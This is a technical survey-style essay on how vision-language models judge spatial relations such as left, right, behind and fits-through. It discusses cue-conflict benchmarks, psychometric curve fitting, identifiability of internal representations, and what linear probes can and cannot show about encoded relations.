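The cue gives the right answer for exactly half the statements, so a model that follows it scores 50%. The shortcut gap is the model's accuracy when the cue is right minus its accuracy when the cue is wrong. On 600 statements of medium difficulty, with low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 was 85.7% accurate with a gap of 21 points, Gemini 3.6 Flash was 81.7% accurate with a gap of 25 points, and GPT-5.5 was 78.5% accurate with a gap of 35 points.

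Part of these gaps may not be due to the cues. To make the cue wrong for objects that touch, Dan had to hide the point of contact behind a third object, which also made those statements harder to judge. Many of the misleading statements about "between" are borderline. Without "touching" and "between", the gaps are 12, 21 and 27 points.

The clearest evidence comes from asking whether an object fits through a gap. In one scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap only 60, but the cube is much nearer the camera. Measured on the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so the cube fits easily. All three models answered that it does not. After adjustment for difficulty, occlusion and several other factors, differences of 24 points for Opus 5.5, 29 for Gemini and 56 for GPT-5.5 remained on this relation.

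A model's errors can also show which wrong method its answers resemble. Dan compared the models with a simple program that corrects each width for distance but ignores foreshortening, the apparent narrowing of a gap that runs away from the camera. The table gives accuracies on the medium-difficulty misleading statements, with 30 statements in each column.

| Responder | Looks narrow enough but does not fit | Looks too wide but fits |
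|---|---|---|
| Compares widths in pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Corrects for distance only | 93% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 57% |

Opus 5.5 nearly matches the program in the first column and does much better in the second, so most of its remaining errors involve foreshortening. GPT-5.5 often fails even where correcting for distance would be enough. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading statements rose from 33% to 57%, and Opus 5.5's gap for this relation fell from 32 points to 10.

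The models could apply the relations. When Dan replaced the picture with the objects' floor coordinates and stated the definitions, all three were 99% to 100% accurate. Their difficulty was inferring the scene's layout from the picture.

When the models drew overhead maps of the scenes, they usually put the objects in the right order of distance but compressed the depth. GPT-5.5's maps of the medium scenes kept 0.61 of the true depth relative to width, the same as a map copied from the picture, and Opus 5.5's kept 0.83. If a model judged directions from a map like GPT-5.5's, a ball 45° from directly right would seem only 31° from it, and a ball 45° from directly behind would seem 59° from it. The curves for left and right would then be too wide and those for front and behind too narrow, although every peak would be in the right place. This is only a possibility, because the maps poorly predicted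 which individual statements about gaps a model got wrong.

CueClash's results on height are more reassuring. Its main scenes cannot separate height from distance for "closer", because the higher object is always the farther one. Dan therefore made a small set of scenes with objects on pedestals, where height was misleading for 16 statements. Two of the three models got all 16 right, and the other got 15. But on 88 CV-Bench photographs where the farther object was lower in the picture, the models' accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower than on the rest. Dan suggests that height may mislead the models mainly when it is hard to see what the objects are standing on. These photographs could also be harder for other reasons, so the drops in accuracy are an upper limit on the effect of height.

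### When only the appearance changes

A curve can also change for reasons unrelated to position. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses images of a set of blue points and a red copy that has been shifted, enlarged, shrunk or rotated. One task is to identify which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. Because a program draws the images, it can redraw the same arrangement in other colours, at another resolution or with fewer points.

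The open models scored near chance (50%) on these questions, so their original versions could not reveal much about appearance. Gazak and colleagues trained four of them on 1,000 Sophon questions, changing only the earlier layers of the language model, and then varied the number of points.

| Model after training | Left or right, 1 point | Left or right, 30 points | Scale, 1 point | Scale, 30 points |
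|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 90% | 99% | 57% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 75% | 91% | 71% | 93% |
| Idefics3 | 65% | 97% | 55% | 95% |

They conclude that a single point is enough for judging a shift, while judgements of scale improve steadily with more points. The contrast is real but less sharp than that, since Idefics3 also needed more points to judge sideways shifts well. Up and down shifts fit the conclusion better, with scores of 84% to 97% from one point. However, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 95% to 52% as the number of points grew to 30. The shift was just as easy to work out from the larger sets, so Qwen's fall must come from how it processes them.

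Changing the colours affected accuracy much more than changing the resolution. Three of the models gave almost the same results from 256 to 1,024 pixels, although LLaVA-OneVision dropped from 95% at the training resolution of 512 to 85% at 256. Replacing blue and red with green and orange reduced accuracy by 14 to 30 points, and exchanging the roles of blue and red reduced it by 17 to 26 points in three of the four models. The models had partly associated the direction words with the training colours. This may be specific to such narrow training, but it is a good reason to include several colours in a sweep.

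An image's appearance can also shift a model's bias toward one answer. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly answered "Yes" for 55.3% of rotated photographs but only 14.5% of rotated sketches. It correctly answered "No" for every pair that did not match, in both photographs and sketches. We cannot tell from these answers alone how much of the difference arose because the model perceived rotation less well in sketches and how much because it leaned more toward "No".

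### Thresholds, slopes and repeated answers

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with people. They often summarise yes-or-no answers with a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of a "Yes" at each strength of a stimulus. The curve's threshold is the strength at which this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 50%, and its slope shows how quickly the probability changes around the threshold.

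Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this method to eight open VLMs. They showed the models patches of visual noise at contrasts from 0 to 0.8 and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?". For each contrast, level of detail and wording, they collected answers to ten different noise images and calculated the proportion of "Yes". They then fitted a Weibull function:

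$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

Here *c* is the contrast, α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply it rises. The 50% threshold is α(ln 2)^(1/β), and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold. If α is 0.10 and β is 3, the threshold is 0.089 and the sensitivity is about 11.

They used 25 wordings, and the estimates depended on which one they chose. The InternVL2.5 models changed their answers a lot from one wording to another, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was more stable. One possible reason is that some wordings invite "Yes" more than others. The fitted function leaves no room for this, since it is always 0 at zero contrast. Psychologists often add a guess rate γ and a lapse rate λ:

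$$P(c) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\left(1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}\right)$$

If the model in the example answered "Yes" to 30% of blank images, with the same α and β and no lapses, it would reach 50% "Yes" answers at a contrast of 0.070 instead of 0.089. It would seem more sensitive even though its detection had not improved. Similarly, in a spatial sweep, a wording that favours "Yes" can make the region for "right" seem wider.

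A proportion of "Yes" answers is also a different quantity from *p*. If a model always prints its more probable answer, the proportion is the share of images for which the logit difference *d* is above 0. Ten images that each have a *d* of 0.1 give 100% "Yes", although *p* is only 0.52. The slope of such a curve reflects how much *d* varies between images of the same strength, and with identical images it would be a vertical step. The slope of *p* reflects how fast *d* itself changes. If the model samples its answers, the proportion approaches the average *p*, but ten answers are few: near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points. (A curve fitted to many contrasts is more precise than any one of its points.)

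In SpatialTunnel, Min and colleagues scored several models both by *p* and by their printed answers, and the choice of score could greatly change the gap between the two kinds of arrangement. Molmo-7B's gap was 0.078 by *p* but 0.284 by printed answers. For NVILA after 2 million examples, it was 0.127 by *p* and 0.043 by printed answers. Small changes in *p* near 0.5 can flip many answers, while larger changes farther from 0.5 may flip none.

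### A design that separates the candidates

A researcher can test whether a curve for "behind" follows distance or height in the picture by varying the two independently. In ordinary scenes, the ball is either farther away than the car and higher in the picture, or nearer and lower. Putting the car on a pedestal can make a farther ball lower in the picture than the car, and putting the ball on one can make a nearer ball higher. The ball's real size can change with its distance so that it always covers the same number of pixels.

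The following numbers are an invented illustration for the question "Is the ball behind the car?".

| Ball's distance | Ball in the picture | *d* | *p* | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther than the car | Higher | 3.0 | 0.95 | Yes (correct) |
| Farther than the car | Lower | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes (correct) |
| Nearer than the car | Higher | 1.6 | 0.83 | Yes (wrong) |
| Nearer than the car | Lower | −1.0 | 0.27 | No (correct) |

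An ordinary sweep includes only the first and last rows. The model is always right in both, and *d* changes by 4.0 between them. The crossed design separates the effects of distance and height on that change. The average *d* is 1.6 when the ball is farther and 0.3 when it is nearer, so distance accounts for 1.3. It is 2.3 when the ball is higher and −0.4 when it is lower, so height accounts for 2.7, about twice as much. The printed answers alone would make the two look equally important, because the share of "Yes" rises from 50% to 100% with each.

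A researcher can also compare how well each explanation fits. The root mean square error in predicting *d* is 1.35 using distance alone, 0.65 using height alone, and 0.05 using both. In a real study, the researcher should fit the predictions on some scenes and test them on others, because adding a second cue never worsens the fit on the scenes used for fitting. With many positions instead of four cells, the same comparison can use the full curves.

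The other candidates need sweeps in which the relation stays constant:

| What changes | How to change it without changing the relation |
|---|---|
| Height in the picture | Raise the ball or the car on a pedestal |
| Apparent size | Enlarge or shrink the ball where it stands |
| Occlusion | Slide a third object in front of part of the ball |
| Place among the patches | Shift the whole picture a few pixels at a time |
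| Appearance | Change the colours, the lighting or the background |

The curve from each of these should be flat if the model responds only to the relation. In Qwen3-VL, for example, each visual token covers a square 32 pixels across, so a curve that rises and falls every 32 pixels as the picture shifts would suggest that the patch borders affect the answers. Larger shifts would help reveal whether a model uses only the ball's absolute position. A flat curve is informative only if the same model's answers change when the relation changes, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B's flat size curve illustrates.

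Controls can introduce new correlations, as the hidden contacts in CueClash did. If pedestals appeared only in the two unusual combinations, a model could respond to the pedestal instead of the height. Putting pedestals of various heights in all four combinations is safer.

It can be reasonable for a model to judge distance by an object's height in the picture, as people do, because height is good evidence of distance when both objects stand on the same visible floor. To test whether a model uses height sensibly, a researcher could show the pedestals in some pictures and hide their bases behind a low wall in others. A model that takes account of what the objects stand on should rely on height less when the pedestals are visible.

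## Could different internal representations produce the same curve?

The controls described so far vary the ball's height, its size and the look of the scene. If the car always stays in the middle of the picture during a sweep, two models can still produce the same curve even though only one takes the car's position into account.

### Two models with one curve

Suppose two invented models answer the question "Is the ball to the right of the car?" from the camera's viewpoint. Model A encodes the horizontal positions of both objects and subtracts one from the other. Model B encodes only the ball's horizontal position. Let *x*<sub>ball</sub> and *x*<sub>car</sub> be the distances of the objects to the right of the picture's middle, in units of the radius of the ball's circle. The logit differences are

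$$d_A = 2(x_{\text{ball}} - x_{\text{car}}) \qquad d_B = 2x_{\text{ball}}$$

If we ignore perspective, a ball at deviation angle θ is at *x*<sub>car</sub> + cos θ, so

$$d_A = 2\cos\theta \qquad d_B = 2\cos\theta + 2x_{\text{car}}$$

When the car is in the middle, *x*<sub>car</sub> is 0 and the two formulas are the same. Both models are then 100% accurate and produce a perfect cosine curve in *d*. The table gives *d*, with *p* in brackets, for cases where the car moves and the ball circles its new position.

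| Deviation angle | Model A, car anywhere | Model B, car in the middle | Model B, car 1.5 to the right | Model B, car 1.5 to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) | 5 (0.99) | −1 (0.27) |
| 60° | 1 (0.73) | 1 (0.73) | 4 (0.98) | −2 (0.12) |
| 90° | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) | 3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) |
| 120° | −1 (0.27) | −1 (0.27) | 2 (0.88) | −4 (0.02) |
| 180° | −2 (0.12) | −2 (0.12) | 1 (0.73) | −5 (0.01) |

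With the car on the right, Model B answers "Yes" at every position of the ball, and with the car on the left it always answers "No". A single sweep with the car off-centre would not identify Model B. The values with the car on the right match the earlier example of a yes-bias, *d* = 3 + 2 cos θ, so Model A with that bias would give the same curve. Telling the two explanations apart requires a sweep with the car in a second position. Min-max normalisation of *d* within each sweep would hide the difference, because all four columns would become the same curve.

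Both models are special cases of one formula:

$$d = a\,x_{\text{ball}} - b\,x_{\text{car}} + c$$

Model A has *a* = *b* = 2, Model B has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and *c* is a constant bias. When the car stays in the middle, *b* is always multiplied by 0, so we can't determine *b* however many pictures we use.

Swapping the objects is a common way to test whether a model uses both, but it exposes Model B only when the objects are in certain positions. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) uses two such tests. In a location swap, the objects trade places in the picture and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the picture stays the same but "Is the ball to the left or right of the car?" becomes "Is the car to the left or right of the ball?" Both changes reverse the correct answer, and a model passes only if it gets the original and changed versions right. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral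 answered 88.9% of the original questions about photographs correctly, but passed only 81.0% of the role reversals and 78.3% of the location swaps.

Yet Model B would pass both tests whenever the objects are on opposite sides of the middle, since the referent's side alone then gives the answer. If the car is in the middle, reversing the roles does expose Model B. The referent is now the car, which is always at 0, so the curve is flat at *d* = 0, while Model A's curve becomes −2 cos θ. (Real VLMs do seem to compare the two locations, according to Song and colleagues' interventions.)

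### Storing the positions or storing the difference

Moving the car can rule out Model B, but other alternatives to Model A remain. Model C stores only how far the ball is to the right of the car, not the two positions separately, and it gives the same *d* as Model A for every possible picture. Model C is realistic because *Reading Images Like Texts* reports that an object's visual embedding contains enough information to determine its spatial relation to other objects.

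Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this kind of ambiguity in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by *W*₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix *Q*, the output stays the same if *W*₁ becomes *QW*₁ and *W*₂ becomes *W*₂*Q*⁻¹:

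$$W_2 Q^{-1} \, Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Model A fits this form, with hidden representation (*x*<sub>ball</sub>, *x*<sub>car</sub>) and output weights 2 and −2. One choice of *Q* changes the hidden representation to the difference and the sum of the positions, with output weights 2 and 0. A linear probe could still recover both positions, because half the sum plus half the difference gives *x*<sub>ball</sub>. Researchers therefore often treat two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear transformation connects them. Model C keeps only the difference, so no probe could recover the car's position from it.

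These networks can produce the same output from very different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network on items in a hierarchy and found weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the output. Extra requirements can rule out many of these alternatives. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the task and its data determine how similar the hidden representations of any two inputs are. Requiring the network to withstand noise in its weights also narrows the choice, but requiring it to withstand noise in its inputs does not. Knowing how a model was trained may therefore help researchers choose between representations that give the same curve. The proofs apply only to linear networks, but Braun and colleagues' simulations of nonlinear networks supported the results.

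### When do equal outputs imply equivalent representations?

A representation is identifiable up to a linear transformation if, for any two models with the same outputs, an invertible linear transformation maps one model's representations to the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examined this property for a family that includes language models and many image classifiers. Each model in the family turns an input *x* into an embedding vector *f*(*x*) and has an output vector *g*(*y*) for each label *y*. In a language model, the embedding is the last token's final hidden state, and the labels are the vocabulary's tokens. As in a VLM, each label's logit is the dot product of *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

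An earlier theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues build on, says that two such models with identical probabilities for every input and label have linearly equivalent embeddings. It requires diversity, which roughly means that neither the embeddings nor the output vectors all lie in a smaller subspace. The reason is easy to see by comparing each label with a reference label *y*₀:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

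This is one linear equation for *f*(*x*). If the embedding has *M* dimensions, we can solve for it with *M* independent comparisons, given the output vectors. A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so its embedding must be a linear transformation of the first model's. Language models have more than enough labels for this. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and its embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions.

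In practice, two models trained separately never have exactly the same probabilities, so the important question is whether nearly equal ones are enough. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence):

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any positive threshold, there are two models whose KL divergence, averaged over inputs, is below the threshold but whose embeddings are far from linearly equivalent.

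The proof relies on improbable labels hardly affecting the KL divergence. Suppose one model gives a picture of a truck probabilities of 0.998 for "truck", 0.0019 for "ship" and 0.0001 for "horse", and another model swaps the last two. The divergence is only about 0.005, but the first model puts trucks near ships and the second puts them near horses, and the logit difference between "ship" and "horse" changes by 5.9. Nielsen and colleagues rearrange the clusters of embeddings like this and then lengthen the output vectors, which leaves the embeddings unchanged but concentrates the probability on the top label. In their simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings, which is 1 if they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

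To get a guarantee, they define a different distance, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, they divide the log probabilities by their typical spread ψ and measure how much the gap between the models varies across inputs:

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi_p(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]}$$

Here ψ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the label's log probability minus that of the reference label. The full distance takes the largest such value over the labels, includes a similar comparison across labels for each input, and adds two small terms that make it a proper metric. On a logarithmic scale, a change from 0.0019 to 0.0001 is as large as one from 0.19 to 0.01. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions.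 With 3,584 dimensions, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00014. The guarantee also requires the probabilities of all labels but one.

### Do trained models really differ this much?

The theorem about KL divergence proves that such pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one model's embeddings, and between cars and horses in another's. The two models performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55, so similar performance does not guarantee similar representations. The example is weaker support for the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.13, which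 is not small. Their distributions were also too far apart for the new guarantee to be informative about them.

In another experiment, small networks learned to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts for each setup. Wider networks learned distributions that were closer to each other under the new distance, and their representations were more similar. Large models may agree more than the theorem suggests they must, but these networks were at most 256 units wide, so they are only weak evidence about VLMs.

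A follow-up gives a clearer example of how a model can learn to match another's answers without matching its representations. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained student models to imitate a teacher that classified synthetic pictures of birds. The teacher's embeddings also encoded attributes such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to match the teacher's answer probabilities, by minimising the KL divergence, classified the birds better than the teacher, but linear classifiers could recover the attributes from their embeddings only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). When students instead minimised the average absolute difference between their logits and the teacher's, accuracy on the attributes was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. The paper also proves that if two models' logits are close enough,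 their embeddings must be nearly linearly related.

### How much does a Yes/No curve determine?

A sweep meets none of the conditions for these guarantees. Comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" gives one equation for the final hidden state, its projection on one output direction, but determining that state in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would require 3,584 equations. A sweep of 36 pictures is also too small, because 36 hidden states can differ from one another in at most 35 independent directions. Asking "Where is the ball?" and comparing the logits of "left", "right", "front" and "behind" would give three equations per state, still far fewer than 3,584.

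Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the identifiability theorem to models that lack diversity, and worked out which linear properties all models with the same next-token probabilities share. But their result also assumes that the models agree on the whole next-token distribution, whereas two models can match on "Yes" and "No" while disagreeing about every other token. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that agreement on a task guarantees agreement on any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. Asking whether the ball is to the right of the car is a coarser version of asking where the ball is, so a model's answers to the first question constrain its representation less than its answers to the second would.

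The guarantees also cover only the last layer, whereas the model may compare positions in its middle layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that if models with the same training objective end up with the same outputs, their representations at an earlier layer nearly match after a rotation, reflection or shift. The match is closer when the rest of the network better preserves distances between representations, which they acknowledge is hard to test. This condition fails for a Yes/No curve because a function that reduces thousands of numbers to one logit difference cannot preserve distances. Model A, for example, gives the same *d* when both objects are on the left as when both are on the right.

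Even within a single VLM, the answer can stay the same while the hidden states change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) added text such as "Answer is X" to pictures and asked Qwen3-VL-2B multiple-choice questions about them. The model kept its answer about 81% of the time, but its final-layer states moved on average 78% of the typical distance between the states for unrelated pictures. That average includes cases where the answer changed, and the states came from text the model generated freely, which adds some variation. The states might also be expected to reflect the added text, since it was new information. When Wani and colleagues shifted the picture instead, the states moved only 4% as far.

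### What can a curve refute?

Curves are better at ruling out representations than at confirming them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, explains that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. But similar outputs do not imply similar representations. The same reasoning applies to a claim about what a single model represents. If the claim implies that two pictures should give the same probability and they don't, some part of the claim is wrong.

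The table shows how *d* would change under each of the two models. The question is whether the ball is to the right of the car, except where the question is reversed.

| Test | Under Model A | Under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ball and the car to the right together | *d* stays the same | *d* rises |
| Move only the car to the right | *d* falls | *d* stays the same |
| Put the car in the middle and reverse the roles in the question | the curve turns upside down | the curve is flat at 0 |
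| Swap two objects that are equally far from the middle, on opposite sides | *d* changes sign | *d* changes sign |

If *d* rises when both objects move together, Model A is wrong, and if *d* stays constant, Model B is wrong. When only the car moves, a constant *d* would rule out Model A and a fall would rule out Model B. Moving only the ball can't separate them. A real model could also match neither. If *d* = 2*x*<sub>ball</sub> − *x*<sub>car</sub>, for example, *d* rises when the objects move together and falls when only the car moves. Instead of choosing between the two extremes, a researcher can estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from pictures in which the two positions vary independently.

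These refutations do not all tell us equally much about the model's internal representations. If *d* falls when only the car moves, then, subject to the usual controls, the final hidden state must carry some information that depends on the car's position, so the model does not encode only the ball's position. But if *d* stays the same, that refutes Model A only as an account of how the answer arises, since the model could still encode the car's position without using it.

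Asking several questions about each picture adds to the evidence. When the picture comes before the question, every question tests the same visual hidden states. If the answers about "behind" differ between two pictures whose objects have the same left-right positions, these states must carry more than those positions. More questions can reveal other information the states must carry, but they can never show that nothing has been missed.

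Curves can be useful evidence even if they don't identify a unique representation. If a researcher fitted *a*, *b* and *c* on a few layouts and the formula then predicted *d* for hundreds of new ones, including some with the roles reversed, any rival explanation would have to match all those predictions, and most of the simple rivals, such as Model B, would fail to do so.

The researcher does have to fix the hypothesis before the test. Someone who wanted to save Model A after *d* rose with both objects could add a bias toward "Yes" that depends on where the car is. With a bias of 2*x*<sub>car</sub>, the formula becomes

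$$d = 2(x_{\text{ball}} - x_{\text{car}}) + 2x_{\text{car}} = 2x_{\text{ball}}$$

which is Model B's. Model C needs no such adjustment to match Model A, since the two agree on every picture and every test in the table. Separating them takes evidence from the hidden states, for example from a probe that tries to recover the car's position.

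## Can a model encode a spatial relation that its answers do not show?

Suppose a researcher moves the ball all the way around the car, and the probability of "Yes" to "Is the ball to the right of the car?" hardly changes. The model may have no information about where the ball is, or it may have the information without using it to answer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a perceptual failure and the second a cognitive failure. The probability curve is flat in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better vision encoder could help with a perceptual failure, while a cognitive failure lies in how the model uses the information it already has.

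To tell the two apart, Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to make pictures that differed in only one respect, such as whether an object was present or which way it faced. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of six small VLMs, two of which were versions of the same model. The probes easily decoded an object's presence from the middle of the vision encoder through to the last layer of the language model. No model's hidden states had a separate direction for orientation, although the layout of the encoder's output sometimes revealed it when the object was near. Sometimes the model answered wrongly even though the probe succeeded, which is a cognitive failure.

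Evidence for a perceptual failure is weaker because it rests on a probe that failed to find the relation. Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge that by "not encoded" they mean only "not linearly encoded".

### What can probes find behind wrong answers?

In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) showed LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and a rotated copy, and asked for the angle between them. The models' answers barely changed with the angle. Over 180 rotations of a picture of a dog, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" 149 times and Qwen 142 times. Yet linear regressions on the output of the models' vision encoders recovered the angle with an average error below 3° for every set of pictures.

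This is good evidence that the encoders do not discard the rotation, but not that they represent orientation in a general way. Each regression was trained on about 144 rotations of one picture and tested on the other 36. The rotations were one degree apart, so most test angles were close to a training angle. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder output also has about 3.4 million numbers, so the regression may have worked largely because similar angles produce similar outputs, which could also be true of the raw pixels. Gopinath and colleagues tested two older LLaVA models on images of a rotated object pasted onto a background, and the estimates became nearly random when the background was rotated too.

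They suggest that language models may struggle to use the information because it is spread over so many numbers. They had to replace at least 540,000 of LLaVA-OneVision's numbers to move the regression's estimate fully to another angle. But this type of regression tends to spread its weights over correlated inputs, so some of the spread may come from the regression itself.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, ran an experiment that more closely resembles a sweep. They kept two objects at fixed distances from the camera and made the farther one look larger or moved it lower in the picture. The models became steadily more likely to call it the closer one. Their answers tracked apparent size or height in the picture instead of distance, which might suggest that the models had no better information about depth.

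Zou and Marttinen trained a linear probe to predict which of two objects was closer from the difference between the average hidden states of their visual tokens. They balanced the training scenes so that neither size nor height predicted the answer. On scenes where height was misleading, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.0% of the time, while the model's answers were right only 42.8% of the time. The probe did depend on the picture, since its accuracy on photographs with misleading heights fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when a grey image replaced the photograph.

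Strengthening the depth signal in the two objects' tokens raised the model's accuracy on the misleading scenes from 42.8% to 71.4%, so the signal can influence the answer. The same procedure helped InternVL3-38B much less (24.2% to 32.2%). How much a readable signal influences the answer may therefore differ between models.

### Can answers contain more than the encodings?

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. The paper compared probes trained at several stages of VLMs with the models' written answers. Probes at the early stages usually did better than the answers at recognising and counting objects. For spatial relations (left, right, above or below), LLaVA-1.5's answers did better than the early-stage probes.

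| Model | Probe on vision encoder | Probe after connector | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.4% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the vision encoders capture little about how objects are arranged, and that LLaVA-1.5's language model makes up for some of the loss because its training data included many spatial examples.

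Training could teach a language model to use spatial information, but not which side of a bench the dog is on in a new picture. A language model given no pictures scored 25.6% on these questions, so LLaVA-1.5-13B's 74% must come largely from the picture. Everything the language model receives about the picture passes through the encoder and the connector, so the probes must have missed information that was there.

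A likely reason is that Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the patches before training the probe. Suppose each patch's vector is the sum of a part *u* for what the patch shows and a part *v* for where it is. With a dog on the left and a bench on the right, the average over the two patches is

$$\frac{(u_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{left}}) + (u_{\text{bench}} + v_{\text{right}})}{2}$$

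If the dog and the bench trade places, the average stays the same. A probe could distinguish objects that are side by side from objects that are one above the other, but its accuracy at identifying which is on the left would be 50%, the level of chance. The probes on the encoders also did not receive the question as input. If the labels did not follow a fixed order of objects, a probe would have no information about which object was the referent, which would also limit its accuracy to about 50%.

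In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) directly observed the effect of pooling in ten image-text similarity models, including CLIP, whose vision encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. These models turn a picture and a caption into one vector each and compare the two with a dot product. The test images showed two cut-out objects on a plain background, with the arrangement turned by 90° at a time. From the single pooled vector, a probe could tell a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one at least 99.8% of the time, but for nine of the ten models it was near chance on which object was on which side. From the separate patch vectors, a probe identified all four arrangements with 81.1% to 98.6% accuracy.

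Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this a pooling failure. On clean photographs of two objects, they found an access failure instead, meaning that the pooled vector contains the relation but the captions cannot reach it. To isolate the left-right information, they took the part of the picture's vector *z* that changes sign when the picture *I* is replaced with its mirror image *FI*:

$$z^- = \frac{z(I) - z(FI)}{2}$$

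A linear probe on this part distinguished left from right 77.1% to 99.0% of the time. But when the models compared a photograph and its mirror image with captions about left and right, the effect of the caption was at chance in all ten models.

The geometry explains how both can be true. Let Δμ be the difference between the average vectors for "left" and "right" photographs, and δ the difference between the vectors for the two captions. The average difference in score is

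$$\Delta\mu \cdot \delta = \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\alpha$$

where α is the angle between them. If the two directions are perpendicular, the score does not separate left from right at all, however far apart the photographs' vectors are. For ordinary captions, the cosine between the caption difference and the direction that best separated the photographs was never larger than 0.079. A search through a million captions left nine models near chance and found a pair that worked 67.8% of the time in the tenth.

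The same formula applies to a probability curve if δ is replaced with the direction from "No" to "Yes", and the photographs' vectors with the last token's final hidden states. But a VLM has many layers that can turn spatial information toward that output direction, so an access failure in CLIP does not show that a VLM built on it also has one.

### What does a successful probe leave open?

A probe may perform part of the computation itself. Suppose a model stores the ball's and the car's horizontal positions but never compares them. A linear probe can give the ball's position a weight of 1 and the car's a weight of −1, and so compute which object is farther right. The probe would be perfectly accurate even though the model never computed the relation.

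More powerful probes widen the problem. The squared distance between the objects is

$$(x_{\text{ball}} - x_{\text{car}})^2 + (y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{car}})^2$$

A linear probe cannot use the four coordinates to calculate the distance, but a small neural network can approximate it. If such a network predicts the distance well, the hidden states must contain enough information to calculate it, but the vision-language model itself may not have done so.

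A common safeguard is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, as Chandhok and colleagues did. High accuracy on the real labels and low accuracy on the shuffled ones shows that the probe didn't just memorise the training examples. It doesn't show whether the model or the probe subtracted the positions, because a probe that does the subtraction itself would also fail on shuffled labels.

A probe may also be picking up information from the question instead of the picture. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, tested for this by replacing the pictures with plain grey ones. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the direction of one object from another and trained probes on the hidden states at the token that determines its answer. Each relation had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

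| Relation | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy with the picture | Model's accuracy with a grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

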